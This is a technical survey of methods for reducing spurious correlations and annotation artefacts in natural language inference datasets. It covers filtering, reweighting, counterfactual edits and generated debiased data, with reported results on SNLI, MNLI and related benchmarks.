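| Training data | SNLI test | Diagnostic set, after SNLI | MNLI matched | Diagnostic set, after MNLI |
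|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 92.0 | 61.8 | 90.2 | 65.0 |
| Random third | 91.3 | 60.4 | 89.8 | 64.6 |
| Hardest third | 91.8 | 62.0 | 89.5 | 65.3 |
| Most ambiguous third | 92.2 | 63.5 | 90.1 | 66.9 |

In-distribution accuracy hardly changed, whereas a product of experts usually lowers it by a point or more. The out-of-distribution gains are small (1.7 and 1.9 points). The diagnostic set has 1,105 examples, so a single score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the table gives the best of three seeds. The gains are more believable because they recur on a question-answering dataset, where training on the ambiguous third raised accuracy on an adversarial test from 81.7% to 83.9%, with standard deviations below one point.

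The paper also compares the method with AFLite on WinoGrande, using each to select a third of the training data. Models trained on the ambiguous examples scored 78.7% in distribution and 87.6% on an older set of similar questions, while those trained on AFLite's selection scored 76.8% and 86.6%. The older set has only 424 questions, so the one-point difference there means little.

RoBERTa needed some easy examples to learn from small subsets of WinoGrande selected for ambiguity. When trained on only the most ambiguous 17% of the dataset or less, it did no better than chance, although it could learn from random subsets of similar size. Replacing a tenth of the 17% with easy examples was enough for training to succeed.

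Many of the hardest examples are also mislabelled. In SNLI, for example, a premise about pedestrians walking down a street is labelled as contradicting the hypothesis "The pedestrians are outside." To find such cases, Swayamdipta and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 1% of WinoGrande and trained a simple classifier to recognise the altered examples by the model's low confidence in their labels. The same procedure flagged about 15,000 of SNLI's roughly 500,000 examples. In a sample that two of the researchers relabelled, 76% of the flagged examples were mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 4% of the others. Any filter that favours difficult examples will therefore tend to collect these errors.

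Cartography reduces word artefacts even though it doesn't consider particular words. Gardner and colleagues took SNLI's ambiguous examples, balanced their labels, and computed the z-statistic of every word. Far fewer words exceeded the significance threshold than in a random sample of the same size, and this was true of common, slightly skewed words as well as extreme ones. This may be part of why ambiguous examples make good training data. WANLI later used them as models for generating new examples.

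### Artefacts created by removal

Gardner and colleagues are uneasy about discarding whole examples because of one feature. The word "nobody", for instance, almost always appears in examples labeled contradiction, so filtering could remove nearly all of them and leave a model too few to learn what the word means.

Removing some examples can also reverse a clue. Gururangan and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that once the contradictions containing "no" are gone, the word appears mostly in neutral and entailed examples and becomes a cue for those labels. Suppose "no" occurs in 800 contradictions, 100 neutral examples and 100 entailments. Removing 700 of the contradictions balances the word exactly. Removing all 800 leaves a training set in which "no" never occurs in a contradiction, so a model could learn to rule out contradiction whenever the word appears. This is worse than the original bias,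 because negation does help to make contradictions.

Liu and colleagues responded to the warning by filtering mostly on longer patterns, such as "There are no", so that "no" remains in other phrases. This makes a reversal less likely but does not rule it out. It is safer to recount how often each word appears with each label as the dataset changes, as z-filtering does after every batch.

### Making some examples count for more

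Reweighting keeps every example in the training set, so it avoids the loss of vocabulary. In *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019) weighted each pair by $1/P(y \mid h)$, where $P(y \mid h)$ is the probability that a hypothesis-only BERT assigns to the correct label. A pair with a probability of 0.9 has a weight of about 1.1, and one with a probability of 0.05 has a weight of 20. A smoothing term limits the most extreme weights.

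They tested this on DIIN, a model from before BERT. When they trained it on MNLI with the smoothing that best neutralised the hypothesis clues, accuracy rose from 41.2% to 48.6% on JOCI but only from 56.7% to 57.2% on SICK, and it fell from 76.2% to 66.7% on MNLI's matched set. The large gain came on JOCI, where MNLI's artefacts point to the wrong label, so a hypothesis-only model trained on MNLI did worse than chance.

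Serrano and colleagues instead tried to balance thousands of words at once. They looked for non-negative weights $q_i$, adding up to 1, such that for every word $w$ and label $l$

$$\frac{\sum_i q_i\,\mathbf{1}[w \text{ occurs in } i \text{ and } y_i = l]}{\sum_i q_i\,\mathbf{1}[w \text{ occurs in } i]} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

The bracketed terms are 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so the constraints are met when each word's weighted occurrences divide equally among the three labels. The constraints covered 3,866 SNLI words, nearly all of those that occur at least 100 times. Since every sentence contains several of these words, reweighting examples to balance one word can unbalance another. The researchers therefore minimised the sum of the squared deviations from 1/3 rather than requiring an exact solution.

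The average absolute deviation fell by about 30%, from 0.057 to 0.040. On MNLI, the optimisation increased the imbalance from an already low 0.022 to 0.084, and the researchers trained no models on those weights.

To see whether the trained models were still biased, they again took the 50 words most strongly tied to each label and compared accuracy on test pairs where such a word appears with its usual label against accuracy on pairs where it appears with another label. They used a permutation test, since the errors of a model that ignores the association should fall on the two groups at random. The test keeps the total number of errors fixed, shuffles them randomly across the pairs, and computes how often the usual-label group's accuracy is at least as high as the observed value.

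Suppose a model gets all 6 usual-label pairs right and 2 of the 4 unusual-label pairs. There are 45 ways to place its two errors among the 10 pairs, and in 6 of them both errors fall in the unusual-label group, so $p = 6/45 \approx 0.13$. With ten times as many pairs and the same accuracies, $p$ is about $3 \times 10^{-10}$. The test is therefore good at detecting a difference but does not directly measure its size.

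RoBERTa-large models trained on ordinary SNLI had $p$-values between $10^{-35}$ and $10^{-22}$. After reweighting, the values were between $1.2 \times 10^{-14}$ and $3.2 \times 10^{-14}$, which is weaker but still overwhelming evidence of bias. Pre-training cannot fully explain the remaining bias, because small LSTMs trained from scratch on the reweighted data were also biased. The modest reduction in imbalance cannot fully explain it either, because on a dataset of duplicate questions, reweighting reduced the imbalance by about 70% and the fine-tuned models still had $p$-values of at most $1.2 \times 10^{-5}$.

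Serrano and colleagues found one likely cause in pairs of adjacent words. In a sample of 200 such pairs from SNLI, the weights that had improved the balance of single words raised the average imbalance from 0.059 to 0.122. A model could therefore recover much of the old bias from phrases.

This can happen with "nobody", which appears in 2,368 contradictions and only 13 other examples. Those 13 would each need, on average, 364 times the weight of a contradiction to reduce the contradictions to a third of the word's total weight. Every phrase in the 13 examples would then become a strong clue to their labels. Reweighting also adds no variety, so the training data would still contain thousands of ways to use "nobody" in a contradiction and only 13 ways to use it in anything else.

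But some of the accuracy gap may have nothing to do with the words. "Favorite" is typical of neutral hypotheses because a photo caption rarely shows what someone likes best. Examples that contain "favorite" but have a different label may be poorly written or wrongly labelled, and a model could do worse on them even if it paid no special attention to the word.

Repeating examples is a cruder form of reweighting, and its benefit was similarly limited. Zhou and Bansal added copies of MNLI examples that had words like "not" or "never" in the hypothesis but were not contradictions. On such examples in a balanced test, an LSTM-based model's accuracy rose from 45.7% to 49.0% with 20,000 copies, but only to 47.9% with 50,000.

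### Too little balance and too much

Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that problems like these are inherent in balancing. They illustrate this with toy reviews, where a model can still exploit phrases after balancing single words, and balancing longer and longer combinations of words eventually leaves nothing to learn.

They illustrate excessive balancing with a label that is 1 when exactly one of two features is present and 0 otherwise. Each feature appears equally often with both labels, so neither is informative alone, but the two together determine the label. Balancing the combinations as well would mean adding every input again with the opposite label, which would leave nothing for a model to learn. The same holds for text once the balancing covers combinations as long as the longest document. They leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing could remove all the spurious correlations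 and still leave enough signal.

Liu and colleagues came close to testing this on SNLI. They removed examples whose hypotheses contained a pattern tied to one label, lowering the threshold in steps, and trained ESIM on the rest. Each filtered set has a random counterpart of the same size. The hard subset is the strict version, which contains 327 pairs whose patterns all point to a wrong label.

| Removes patterns with one label more than | SNLI kept | Full test, filtered | Full test, random | Hard subset, filtered | Hard subset, random |
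|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 87.6 | – | 68.2 | – |
| 80% of the time | 67.4% | 86.2 | 86.9 | 70.9 | 67.9 |
| 70% | 43.8% | 83.8 | 85.9 | 68.8 | 64.2 |
| 60% | 19.8% | 78.6 | 83.6 | 63.6 | 62.2 |
| 50% | 4.0% | 65.3 | 76.8 | 53.8 | 48.9 |

On the hard subset, filtering beat random selection at every threshold, but only the mildest filter did much better than training on the full dataset, and that 2.7-point gain could be due to chance because the subset has only 327 pairs. With the strictest filter, accuracy on the full test was 11.5 points lower than with a random sample. A debiased model should lose some accuracy there, because the clues still work on most test pairs. But the reported scores imply that accuracy was also lower on the pairs that were neither easy nor hard, which lack strong clues, at about 66% compared with 74% for the random sample. The filter had therefore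 probably removed useful examples as well.

Both halves of the argument have some support, but filtering can still be useful. The ambiguous third of SNLI has far fewer word artefacts than a random sample, and a model trained on it was as accurate on SNLI as one trained on the full dataset and slightly more accurate elsewhere. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing can remove some correlations and improve generalisation. They argue against trying to remove them all, and these filters were useful without doing so.

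They also argue that success would be undesirable, because readers need default assumptions. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift, so a reader should assume this unless told otherwise. This argument is more persuasive for commonsense knowledge than for SNLI's worst artefacts, since the link between "nobody" and contradiction is not a fact about the world that a model should use as a default.

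They also object that filtering starts an arms race. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a filtered commonsense test, rose from 47% to 93% within a couple of years, and they expect each stronger model to find subtler correlations that require harsher filters. Rising scores alone are not enough evidence for this, because a model that had become better at the task would also score higher.

One of the three alternatives they suggest is to replace fine-tuning on large datasets with a handful of examples or none, which gives a model less chance to learn the annotators' habits. The model may still learn some of them in pre-training, and GPT-3 became less responsive to swapped MNLI premises after seeing just three examples per label. Another alternative is to let models abstain or ask for more information. A RoBERTa sentiment classifier was 99.99% sure that "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different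 than what I thought" was positive, although the sentence could be positive or negative. NLI's neutral label is not a way to abstain, because it is a definite judgment that the premise neither entails nor contradicts the hypothesis.

Their remaining proposal is to add richer contexts, such as negation, sarcasm and metaphor, so that a model learns when a word's usual association fails. For "nobody", that would mean writing new pairs, because SNLI has so few that contain the word and are not labeled contradiction.

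## Editing examples so that the label changes

Counterfactual augmentation can supply the pairs that SNLI lacks by editing existing examples just enough to change the label and adding the edited copies to the training set. Training on crowdworkers' edits has made models rely less on the hypothesis alone, but has not improved their performance on other datasets more than training on the same number of ordinary examples. Some edits written by language models have done better, though the reason is not fully clear from the experiments.

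### One pair and its edits

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid crowdworkers to edit SNLI pairs. In one pair, the premise is "An older man with glasses raises his eyebrows in surprise", and the hypothesis "The man has no glasses" contradicts it. Workers changed the hypothesis to "The man wears glasses" for entailment and "The man wears bifocals" for neutral. In other tasks they edited only the premise. For example, a premise about an elderly woman in a crowd entails "There is an elderly woman in a crowd", but changing "woman" to "person" in the premise makes the pair neutral.

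Workers edited each original pair twice in each way, once for each of the other labels. Other workers checked the new labels, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data. The resulting training set has about 1,700 original pairs and 6,664 edited ones.

Editing the premise should remove the clues in the hypothesis, because the same hypothesis appears once with each label and $p(l \mid w)$ is 1/3 for every word in it. Editing the hypothesis balances the labels only for the words the worker keeps. In the example above, "the man" appears with all three labels, but "no" still appears only in the contradiction.

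A hypothesis-only model trained on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs scored 60.2% on unedited test pairs. Trained on the same number of pairs, some original and some edited, it scored 44.0%, and trained on edited pairs alone it scored 32.4%, below the majority baseline of 34.7%. When edited pairs replaced ordinary training data, BERT, given both sentences, improved from 44.6% to 64.6% on test pairs with edited premises but fell from 77.8% to 73.5% on unedited pairs. The edited test pairs came from the same project as the training edits, so the improvement does not show that the model generalises to data collected differently. Kaushik and colleagues tested such generalisation only for classifying the sentiment of reviews, where training on edits nearly always helped.

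### No better than ordinary data

In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) tested whether counterfactual augmentation improves generalization in NLI, which earlier work had left untested. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on three training sets, with 20 runs for each round of training, and evaluated the models on MNLI and two diagnostic collections. They drew the ordinary SNLI set five times to reduce the influence of any one sample.

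| Training set | Pairs | Distinct words | Distinct four-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 8,300 | 6,200 | 60,200 |
| Originals and edits | 8,300 | 4,800 | 42,500 |
| Originals alone | 1,700 | 3,500 | 21,500 |

Adding the edits to the originals raised median accuracy on MNLI only to about the level reached by training on the same amount of ordinary SNLI data, so the edits helped only as extra data. One likely reason is that an edited copy repeats most of the original's wording, which leaves the augmented set with only about 70% as many distinct four-word sequences as the ordinary set.

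Results on the diagnostic tests were mostly similar, except on the negation stress test, where models trained with the edits did worse than both models trained on ordinary SNLI and models trained on the 1,700 originals alone.

Even if edits were no better than new examples, they could be worth buying if they cost less. Huang and colleagues assume that workers take about as long to edit a sentence as to write one, and on that assumption they see no obvious value in paying for edits as training data.

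Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, made the same comparison with five seeds. BERT scored 60.2% on MNLI with the edited data and 59.7% with ordinary SNLI, a difference well within the variation between runs. The edits lowered the accuracy of RoBERTa, the stronger model, which scored 70.0% with the edited data and 73.8% with ordinary SNLI. In their learning curves, edited data gave higher accuracy only when there were fewer than about 2,000 training examples.

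### What the edits leave out

Joshi and He think the edits change too few kinds of feature. Suppose the premise describes a lady with two children eating pizza, and a worker turns an entailed hypothesis into a contradiction by replacing "eating" with "drinking". Only the verb differs between the two hypotheses. The word "two" appears with both labels, as an unedited artefact would, so a model may learn to ignore it and miss the contradiction when another hypothesis mentions three children.

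They formalise this with a linear model. The label $y$ is 1 or −1, the robust features have mean $y\mu_r$, and the spurious ones have mean $y\mu_s$. An ideal edit moves the robust features to the other label's mean and leaves the spurious ones in place. Over the originals and edits together, the spurious features are then uncorrelated with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[x_s\,y] = \tfrac12\mu_s + \tfrac12(-\mu_s) = 0.$$

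Least-squares regression gives zero weight to spurious features that the edits don't change, which is the purpose of the editing. But it also gives zero weight to any unchanged robust features.

Whether the edits help overall depends on how much they cover. Let the robust and spurious features be equally informative, with $\lVert\mu_r\rVert = \lVert\mu_s\rVert = 1$ and unit variances, and let $a$ be the part of $\lVert\mu_r\rVert^2$ that belongs to the edited features. On test data where the spurious features are pure noise, the mean squared difference from an ideal model's predictions is $1/6$ without edits and

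$$\frac{1-a}{2(1+a)}$$

with them. Editing all the robust features removes the error, while editing a fifth of them ($a = 0.2$) doubles it. The two errors are equal at $a = 1/2$. (The paper gives a threshold of about 0.77, apparently an algebra slip, but the qualitative conclusion is the same.)

Joshi and He found the same problem in the crowdworkers' edits. They sorted the edits by type and trained RoBERTa on 700 originals and 700 edits of a single type, with 1,400 ordinary SNLI examples for comparison:

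| Training data | Tested on replaced words | Tested on insertions | Tested on negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 75.2 | 74.9 | 69.3 |
| Replaced words | 79.7 | 68.6 | 66.0 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 55.0 |
| Replaced phrases | 77.1 | 76.4 | 66.8 |

Training on insertions helped with insertions but lowered accuracy on negation by 14 points. Training on replacements of whole phrases generalised better, probably because that category covers many kinds of change. When Joshi and He kept the dataset size at 1,400 and added more types of edit, accuracy on MNLI rose.

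Editing also strengthened some correlations. Workers often made contradictions by inserting a negation, so contradictions were even more common among edited hypotheses containing "no", "not" or "n't" than among original hypotheses containing these words. On MNLI pairs that have a negation in the hypothesis but are not contradictions, accuracy was 55.7% after training on the edited data and 63.3% after training on ordinary SNLI. Entailment also became more common among pairs with high word overlap.

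Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PairCFR*, tried to fix the neglect of unedited features through the training objective. Under the ordinary loss, the quickest way to separate an original from its edited copy is to put a large weight on whatever the editor changed. PairCFR places both in the same batch and adds a contrastive loss, which pulls together the representations of examples with the same label and pushes apart those with different labels. For example $i$ and a same-label example $p$, the added term is

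$$-\log \frac{e^{s_{ip}/\tau}}{e^{s_{ip}/\tau} + \sum_n e^{s_{in}/\tau}},$$

where $s$ is the cosine similarity of two representations, $\tau$ is a scaling constant, and $n$ runs over all examples in the batch with a different label. These include the edited copy but also unrelated sentences that differ from example $i$ in many ways, so the model has a reason to keep using the other features. With Kaushik and colleagues' data, this gave the best results on three of four out-of-distribution test sets for NLI, across four models, though some of the margins were slight.

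### How often an edit should change the label

Gardner and colleagues asked when edits remove artefacts from single words. They define *edit sensitivity* as the probability that the label changes, given that a particular feature is present in the edited example. For a task with two labels, they show that the edited data is unbiased if this probability is one half for every feature. (The other solutions are to start with unbiased data or to change every feature every time, neither of which is practical.)

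A word that the edit leaves in place shows why. If a share $q$ of its occurrences had label 1 and the edit changes the label with probability $s$, the new share is

$$q(1-s) + (1-q)s,$$

which is 1/2 for any $q$ when $s = 1/2$. If $q$ is 0.9 and every edit changes the label, the new share is 0.1, and the word is now a clue to the other label. Mixing equal numbers of originals and edits would cancel this out, but not for words that the editors themselves keep inserting. For three labels, the equivalent rule is that the new label should be equally likely to be any of the three, so that it differs from the old one two times in three.

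The proof assumes that features, the chance of editing them, and the chance of a label change are all independent. People who insert "not" whenever they need a contradiction violate this assumption. Gardner and colleagues say no human editing of language could meet it, and they offer the result as a guideline for monitoring edits.

Their check on existing data fits the guideline. In an edited version of BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about paragraphs, the median sensitivity per word was 0.429, and almost no word in the edited questions had a significant link to the answer. In edited IMDb film reviews, every edit changed the label, and words were about as skewed as before. But the check compares only two datasets, and neither is for NLI.

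### Edits written by language models

In *Tailor*, Ross, Wu and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned the language model T5 to rewrite a sentence according to control codes. The codes specify the role of each phrase (who acts, on whom, where, when), how much of its wording to keep, and the tense and voice of the verb. To edit a sentence, a user changes a code and the model regenerates the sentence. Training also penalised outputs that conflicted with the codes, which raised the share of phrases with the requested role from 60.3% to 70.5%.

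One edit to SNLI swaps the subject and object of a hypothesis, turning "This collection contains 16 El Grecos" into "16 El Grecos contain this collection". The original sentence becomes the premise and the swapped version becomes the hypothesis. Adding about 11,000 such pairs, 2% of the training set, raised RoBERTa's average accuracy on HANS over 20 seeds from 64.7% to 70.5% and left accuracy on SNLI unchanged. Accuracy rose from 30.5% to 59.7% on HANS's non-entailed examples but fell from 99.0% to 81.3% on entailed ones, so part of the gain comes from predicting entailment less often. The swap also closely matches one of the patterns HANS tests for.

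Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *DISCO*, used GPT-3 to write more varied edits, and an NLI model to choose among them:

1. Select ambiguous SNLI examples with dataset cartography.
2. Split each premise into phrases with a parser.
3. Blank out one phrase at a time and ask GPT-3 to fill the gap so that the unchanged hypothesis gets a chosen new label. Nobody knows in advance which phrase can change the label, so this step produces far more edits than needed.
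4. Discard edits that copy the prompt, repeat too much of the hypothesis or use negation as a shortcut.
5. Use a DeBERTa "teacher" to compute how much the edit, which turns premise $P$ into $P'$, raises the probability of the new label $l'$ for hypothesis $H$,

$$\Delta = p(l' \mid P', H) - p(l' \mid P, H),$$

and keep the edits with a large increase.

Chen and colleagues then trained RoBERTa-large on 100,000 SNLI pairs with and without several kinds of edit. QNLI, one of the transfer tests, is question-answering data converted to NLI.

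| Training data | Pairs | SNLI hard subset | Stress tests | HANS | MNLI hard subset | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of SNLI | 100,000 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 65.8 | 78.0 | 73.4 |
| With crowd edits | 108,330 | 82.8 | 71.3 | 65.5 | 79.0 | 72.8 |
| With Tailor edits | 192,457 | 79.5 | 62.7 | 55.8 | 64.1 | 71.4 |
| With DISCO edits | 165,418 | 84.1 | 77.0 | 70.1 | 80.5 | 77.7 |
| DISCO data alone | 75,000 | 83.5 | 76.3 | 70.7 | 79.2 | 79.1 |
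| All of SNLI | 549,367 | 82.2 | 72.4 | 73.1 | 78.5 | 64.5 |

The DISCO edits improved scores on every test, by 2 to 8 points. The HANS result is the least convincing, because a model trained on all of SNLI scored higher and the paper does not report entailed and non-entailed examples separately. Another test used pairs made from SNLI's hard subset and required a model to label both the original and its edited copy correctly. The score on these pairs rose from 51.1% to 60.3% with the DISCO edits, compared with 54.1% for the crowd edits.

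### Diversity, scale or filtering

Chen and colleagues added about 65,000 pairs from DISCO and only 8,330 from crowd workers, so the comparison does not show that one DISCO edit helps more than one crowd edit. But scale cannot fully explain DISCO's advantage, because training on the 75,000 DISCO pairs alone gave higher scores than training on 100,000 ordinary pairs on all ten of the paper's robustness and transfer tests, while adding 92,000 Tailor pairs lowered all ten scores. Some of the advantage may come from starting with ambiguous examples, which are good training data even without edits, and the paper does not control for this.

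Diversity has the best direct support, because Joshi and He varied it while holding the size fixed. DISCO's edits are more varied than the crowdsourced ones, scoring 0.23 against 0.79 on a measure of how much the examples repeat each other's wording. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) also found that looser, more varied edits improved sentiment classifiers, in some settings by more than handmade edits did.

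Filtering is harder to judge, because Chen and colleagues did not train a model on unfiltered edits. More accurate labels are an unlikely explanation, since human annotators agreed with the intended label for 83.1% of DISCO's edits and 82.6% of the crowd's. But the filter also removed edits with heavy overlap or negation, the two correlations that had grown in the crowd data. The teacher model may also have contributed its own knowledge. If its training data included MNLI, as is common for such models, the MNLI results are not a clean test of transfer. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) provides some evidence for checking edits. Training on a language model's unchecked edits raised accuracy on edited test pairs from 62.8% to 68.7%, while training on validated edits raised it to 74.6%. The two sets of edits came from different methods, so validation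 may not account for the whole difference.

Román Jaimes had gpt-5-mini edit the premises of SNLI examples to change their labels, using examples whose hypotheses contained any of the 20 strongest two-word clues for each label. An edit was kept only if two judge models both approved it. After training on contrast pairs, each made up of an original example and its edited version, the small encoder ELECTRA labelled both examples in a pair correctly 81.0% of the time, up from 63.5%. Training only on the contrast pairs lowered its accuracy on ordinary SNLI from 89.4% to 84.1%, but mixing in a fresh sample of SNLI in every epoch kept it at 88.4%.

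The test pairs came from the same pipeline as the training pairs, and there was no test on outside data. The judges also had to assume that anything the premise left out was absent from the scene, a convention that would not suit most text outside photo captions. The edits did not fully remove the clues. The share of "Nobody is" examples labelled contradiction fell from 100% to 50%, which the paper calls chance level, but the other half are all labelled entailment, so the phrase still rules out the neutral label.

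*Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) reports worse results on XNLI, a multilingual NLI dataset. Training on edits written by language models consistently made models less robust in English, although training on edits in several languages helped in Arabic, Hindi and Swahili. Nearly all of this evidence concerns encoders and other small models. *COFFEQA* (October 2026), a study of question answering, notes that there has been little research on fine-tuning large language models with counterfactual edits.

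## Generating a debiased dataset step by step

Editing an existing example keeps most of its wording, whereas a language model fine-tuned on a whole dataset can write entirely new pairs. The model also learns to reproduce the annotators' habits, so its output needs filtering. *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (Wu et al., 2022) presents new versions of SNLI and MNLI built this way. A generator writes labelled pairs, an NLI model removes those with doubtful labels, and *z-filtering* removes those that would strengthen a spurious correlation. The resulting training set works with any NLI model and any loss.

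### Writing the premise, the label and the hypothesis

The generator is GPT-2 large, a language model from 2019 that predicts text one token at a time. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned it on the original dataset, writing out each pair as premise $P$, label $l$ and hypothesis $H$, in that order:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLE}} = -\sum_i \big[\log p(P_i) + \log p(l_i \mid P_i) + \log p(H_i \mid l_i, P_i)\big].$$

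The crowdworkers had followed the same order. In preliminary trials it did better than two orders that put the hypothesis before the label.

With this loss alone, the generator often wrote hypotheses that did not fit their labels. One likely reason is that the premise makes most of a hypothesis's words predictable, so the model can reach a low loss while making little use of the label. Wu and colleagues therefore added *unlikelihood training*, which lowers the probability of chosen tokens. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to stop language models from repeating themselves. On average, 43% of the word sequences checked in a standard model's output were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues penalized tokens that had already appeared by $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model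 gives the token.

For NLI, the penalty applies to a real hypothesis placed after a wrong label $l'$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{consistency}} = -\sum_i \sum_t \log\big(1 - p(H_{i,t} \mid l'_i, P_i, H_{i,<t})\big).$$

Suppose the premise is "A man naps on a bench" and the hypothesis is "The man is asleep", but the label has been changed to contradiction. If the generator gives "asleep" a probability of 0.9, the penalty for that word is 2.30, compared with 0.11 at a probability of 0.1. The penalty also applies to words such as "the", which suit any label, but for those words the ordinary loss favors a higher probability. The full loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLE}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{consistency}}$.

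### Keeping pairs with a confident label

Some of the generated pairs are ungrammatical or mislabelled, so Wu and colleagues filtered them with a RoBERTa-large NLI model fine-tuned on the original dataset. They kept a pair only if this model gave the intended label a probability above 0.95. They drew 5 million SNLI samples from the final version of the generator, and the dataset sizes in the paper imply that about 2.03 million passed.

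This step is weak because the checking model was itself trained on the biased data. A correct entailment containing "nobody" must score above 0.95 on a model trained on data where the word appears almost only in contradictions. The filter may therefore remove some of the examples that debiasing needs, and it may keep a wrongly labelled example if the label fits a shortcut. It also favours easy examples, whereas Swayamdipta and colleagues got their best results from ambiguous ones.

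The samples printed in the paper show that errors get through. In the debiased MNLI, a premise about what Pulitzer Prizes are given for is supposedly contradicted by "You won a prize when you eat blueberries at dinner". Another hypothesis, "Ismail Marare translated The Three-Aral", garbles the author's name and the title given in its premise.

### Choosing the features

Z-filtering needs a list of features that should not predict the label. Wu and colleagues chose these:

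| Feature | Details | Example in SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Single words and word pairs | Counted separately for premise and hypothesis | "sleeping" in the hypothesis, contradiction: z = 92.9 |
| Hypothesis length | Number of tokens | Fewer than five tokens, which favours entailment |
| Length ratio | Hypothesis tokens divided by premise tokens | |
| Lexical overlap | Share of the hypothesis's tokens that are also in the premise | Above 0.8, entailment: z = 123.3 |
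| Hypothesis-only prediction | Label chosen by a BERT-base hypothesis-only model | Predicts neutral, label neutral: z = 436.1 |
| Null feature | Present in every example | |

The null feature keeps the labels balanced. If contradictions become too common, the null feature's z-statistic for contradiction rises, and the filter starts rejecting contradictions whatever they contain.

The hypothesis-only prediction has by far the highest z-statistic for every label. For contradiction, it is 433.9. If the classifier predicts contradiction for about a third of the pairs, this means about 81% of those predictions are correct. That is well above the usual test accuracy of such models, presumably because this one is being evaluated on its own training data.

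The z-statistic also rises with a phrase's frequency, so the filter can flag a harmless phrase. In Román Jaimes's counts for SNLI, "in the" and "no one" have similar z-statistics (about 33 and 34), although 42% of the examples with "in the" are contradictions, compared with 93% for "no one".

### Filtering batch by batch

Z-filtering goes through the candidates once:

1. Start with an empty dataset, or with a seed dataset that stays in whole.
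2. Compute the z-statistic of every feature with every label in the dataset so far. For each label, list the 20 features with the highest values.
3. Take the next batch of candidates. Reject a candidate if any of its features is on the list for its own label, and add it to the dataset otherwise.
4. Go back to step 2 until no candidates are left.

Suppose the generator writes the premise "Two men are repairing a roof", the label "contradiction", and the hypothesis "Nobody is working". The label is correct, so the pair probably passes the confidence filter. What happens next depends on the examples already in the dataset. The first row below uses SNLI's real counts for "nobody", and the other two use invented counts.

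| Dataset so far | "Nobody" in contradictions | "Nobody" with other labels | z for contradiction | Lowest z on the list | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SNLI as the seed | 2,368 | 13 | 68.4 | At most 62.7 | Rejected |
| Started empty, early on | 60 | 10 | 9.3 | 8.0 | Rejected |
| Started empty, later | 60 | 50 | 4.7 | 12.0 | Accepted |

The pair in the last row is accepted on the assumption that none of its other features are on the list. That assumption is strong, because a hypothesis-only classifier would almost certainly label "Nobody is working" a contradiction. If that prediction is on the contradiction list, the pair is rejected regardless of the count for "nobody".

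The premise "The playground is empty" and the hypothesis "Nobody is on the playground" form a pair labelled entailment. The filter checks the pair only against the entailment list, which does not include "nobody". Three of the hypothesis's five words overlap with the premise, which is below the suspicious range, so the pair can enter even when the original SNLI is the seed. Gardner and colleagues worried that filtering might remove "nobody" from the data altogether. Z-filtering reduces that danger because it blocks a word only when it appears with the label that word favours, but the generator must still write enough pairs like this one, and the confidence filter must let them through.

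The order of the candidates matters because the filter never reconsiders a rejected pair. The batch size, which Wu and colleagues do not state, also matters because the lists stay fixed within a batch. A large batch can therefore admit many examples with the same spurious feature before the lists are updated. If the dataset started empty and all the candidates came in a single batch, the filter would reject nothing. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2025) reused the algorithm in *FinNLI* on machine-written hypotheses about company reports, with 20 features per label and batches of 200. They found that smaller batches and longer lists removed more examples and left lower z-statistics.

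### Retraining the generator on its rejected examples

Even after the confidence filter, z-filtering removed about 85% of the first generator's output for SNLI. The generator had learned the dataset's spurious correlations along with the task, so adding its output to SNLI without z-filtering would have strengthened them.

To waste less, Wu and colleagues ran z-filtering on the original dataset, which kept about 127,000 of SNLI's 549,367 pairs. They then fine-tuned the generator further. The accepted pairs $\mathcal{Z}$ contributed the ordinary loss, and the rejected pairs $\mathcal{Z}^-$ contributed a masked one:

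$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{debias}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{MLE}}(\mathcal{Z}) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}}(\mathcal{Z}^-), \qquad \alpha = 1,$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}} = -\sum_{I \in \mathcal{Z}^-} \sum_t \log\big(m_t\,p(I_t \mid I_{<t}) + (1 - m_t)(1 - p(I_t \mid I_{<t}))\big).$$

$I_t$ is token $t$ of a rejected pair. If the token contributes to a listed feature, the mask $m_t$ is 0 and the term becomes the penalty $-\log(1-p)$. Otherwise $m_t$ is 1 and the term is the usual $-\log p$. For example, if a contradiction is rejected only because its hypothesis contains "is sleeping", the model learns to make those two words less likely in that position and trains on the rest of the pair as usual.

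Without the mask, the penalty also fell on harmless words, which led to ungrammatical output. The mask only partly solves this. When the listed feature is the length, the overlap or the hypothesis-only prediction, no single word is responsible, so the penalty falls on every token of the hypothesis. This probably happens to many of the rejected pairs, because the hypothesis-only prediction is a very strong feature.

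The sizes Wu and colleagues give for their SNLI datasets show how much the retraining helped:

| Generated SNLI pairs | First generator | Retrained generator |
|---|---|---|
| Left after the confidence filter | 3.17 million | 2.03 million |
| Left after z-filtering from an empty start | About 0.48 million | 0.81 million |
| Share that z-filtering rejected | About 85% | About 60% |

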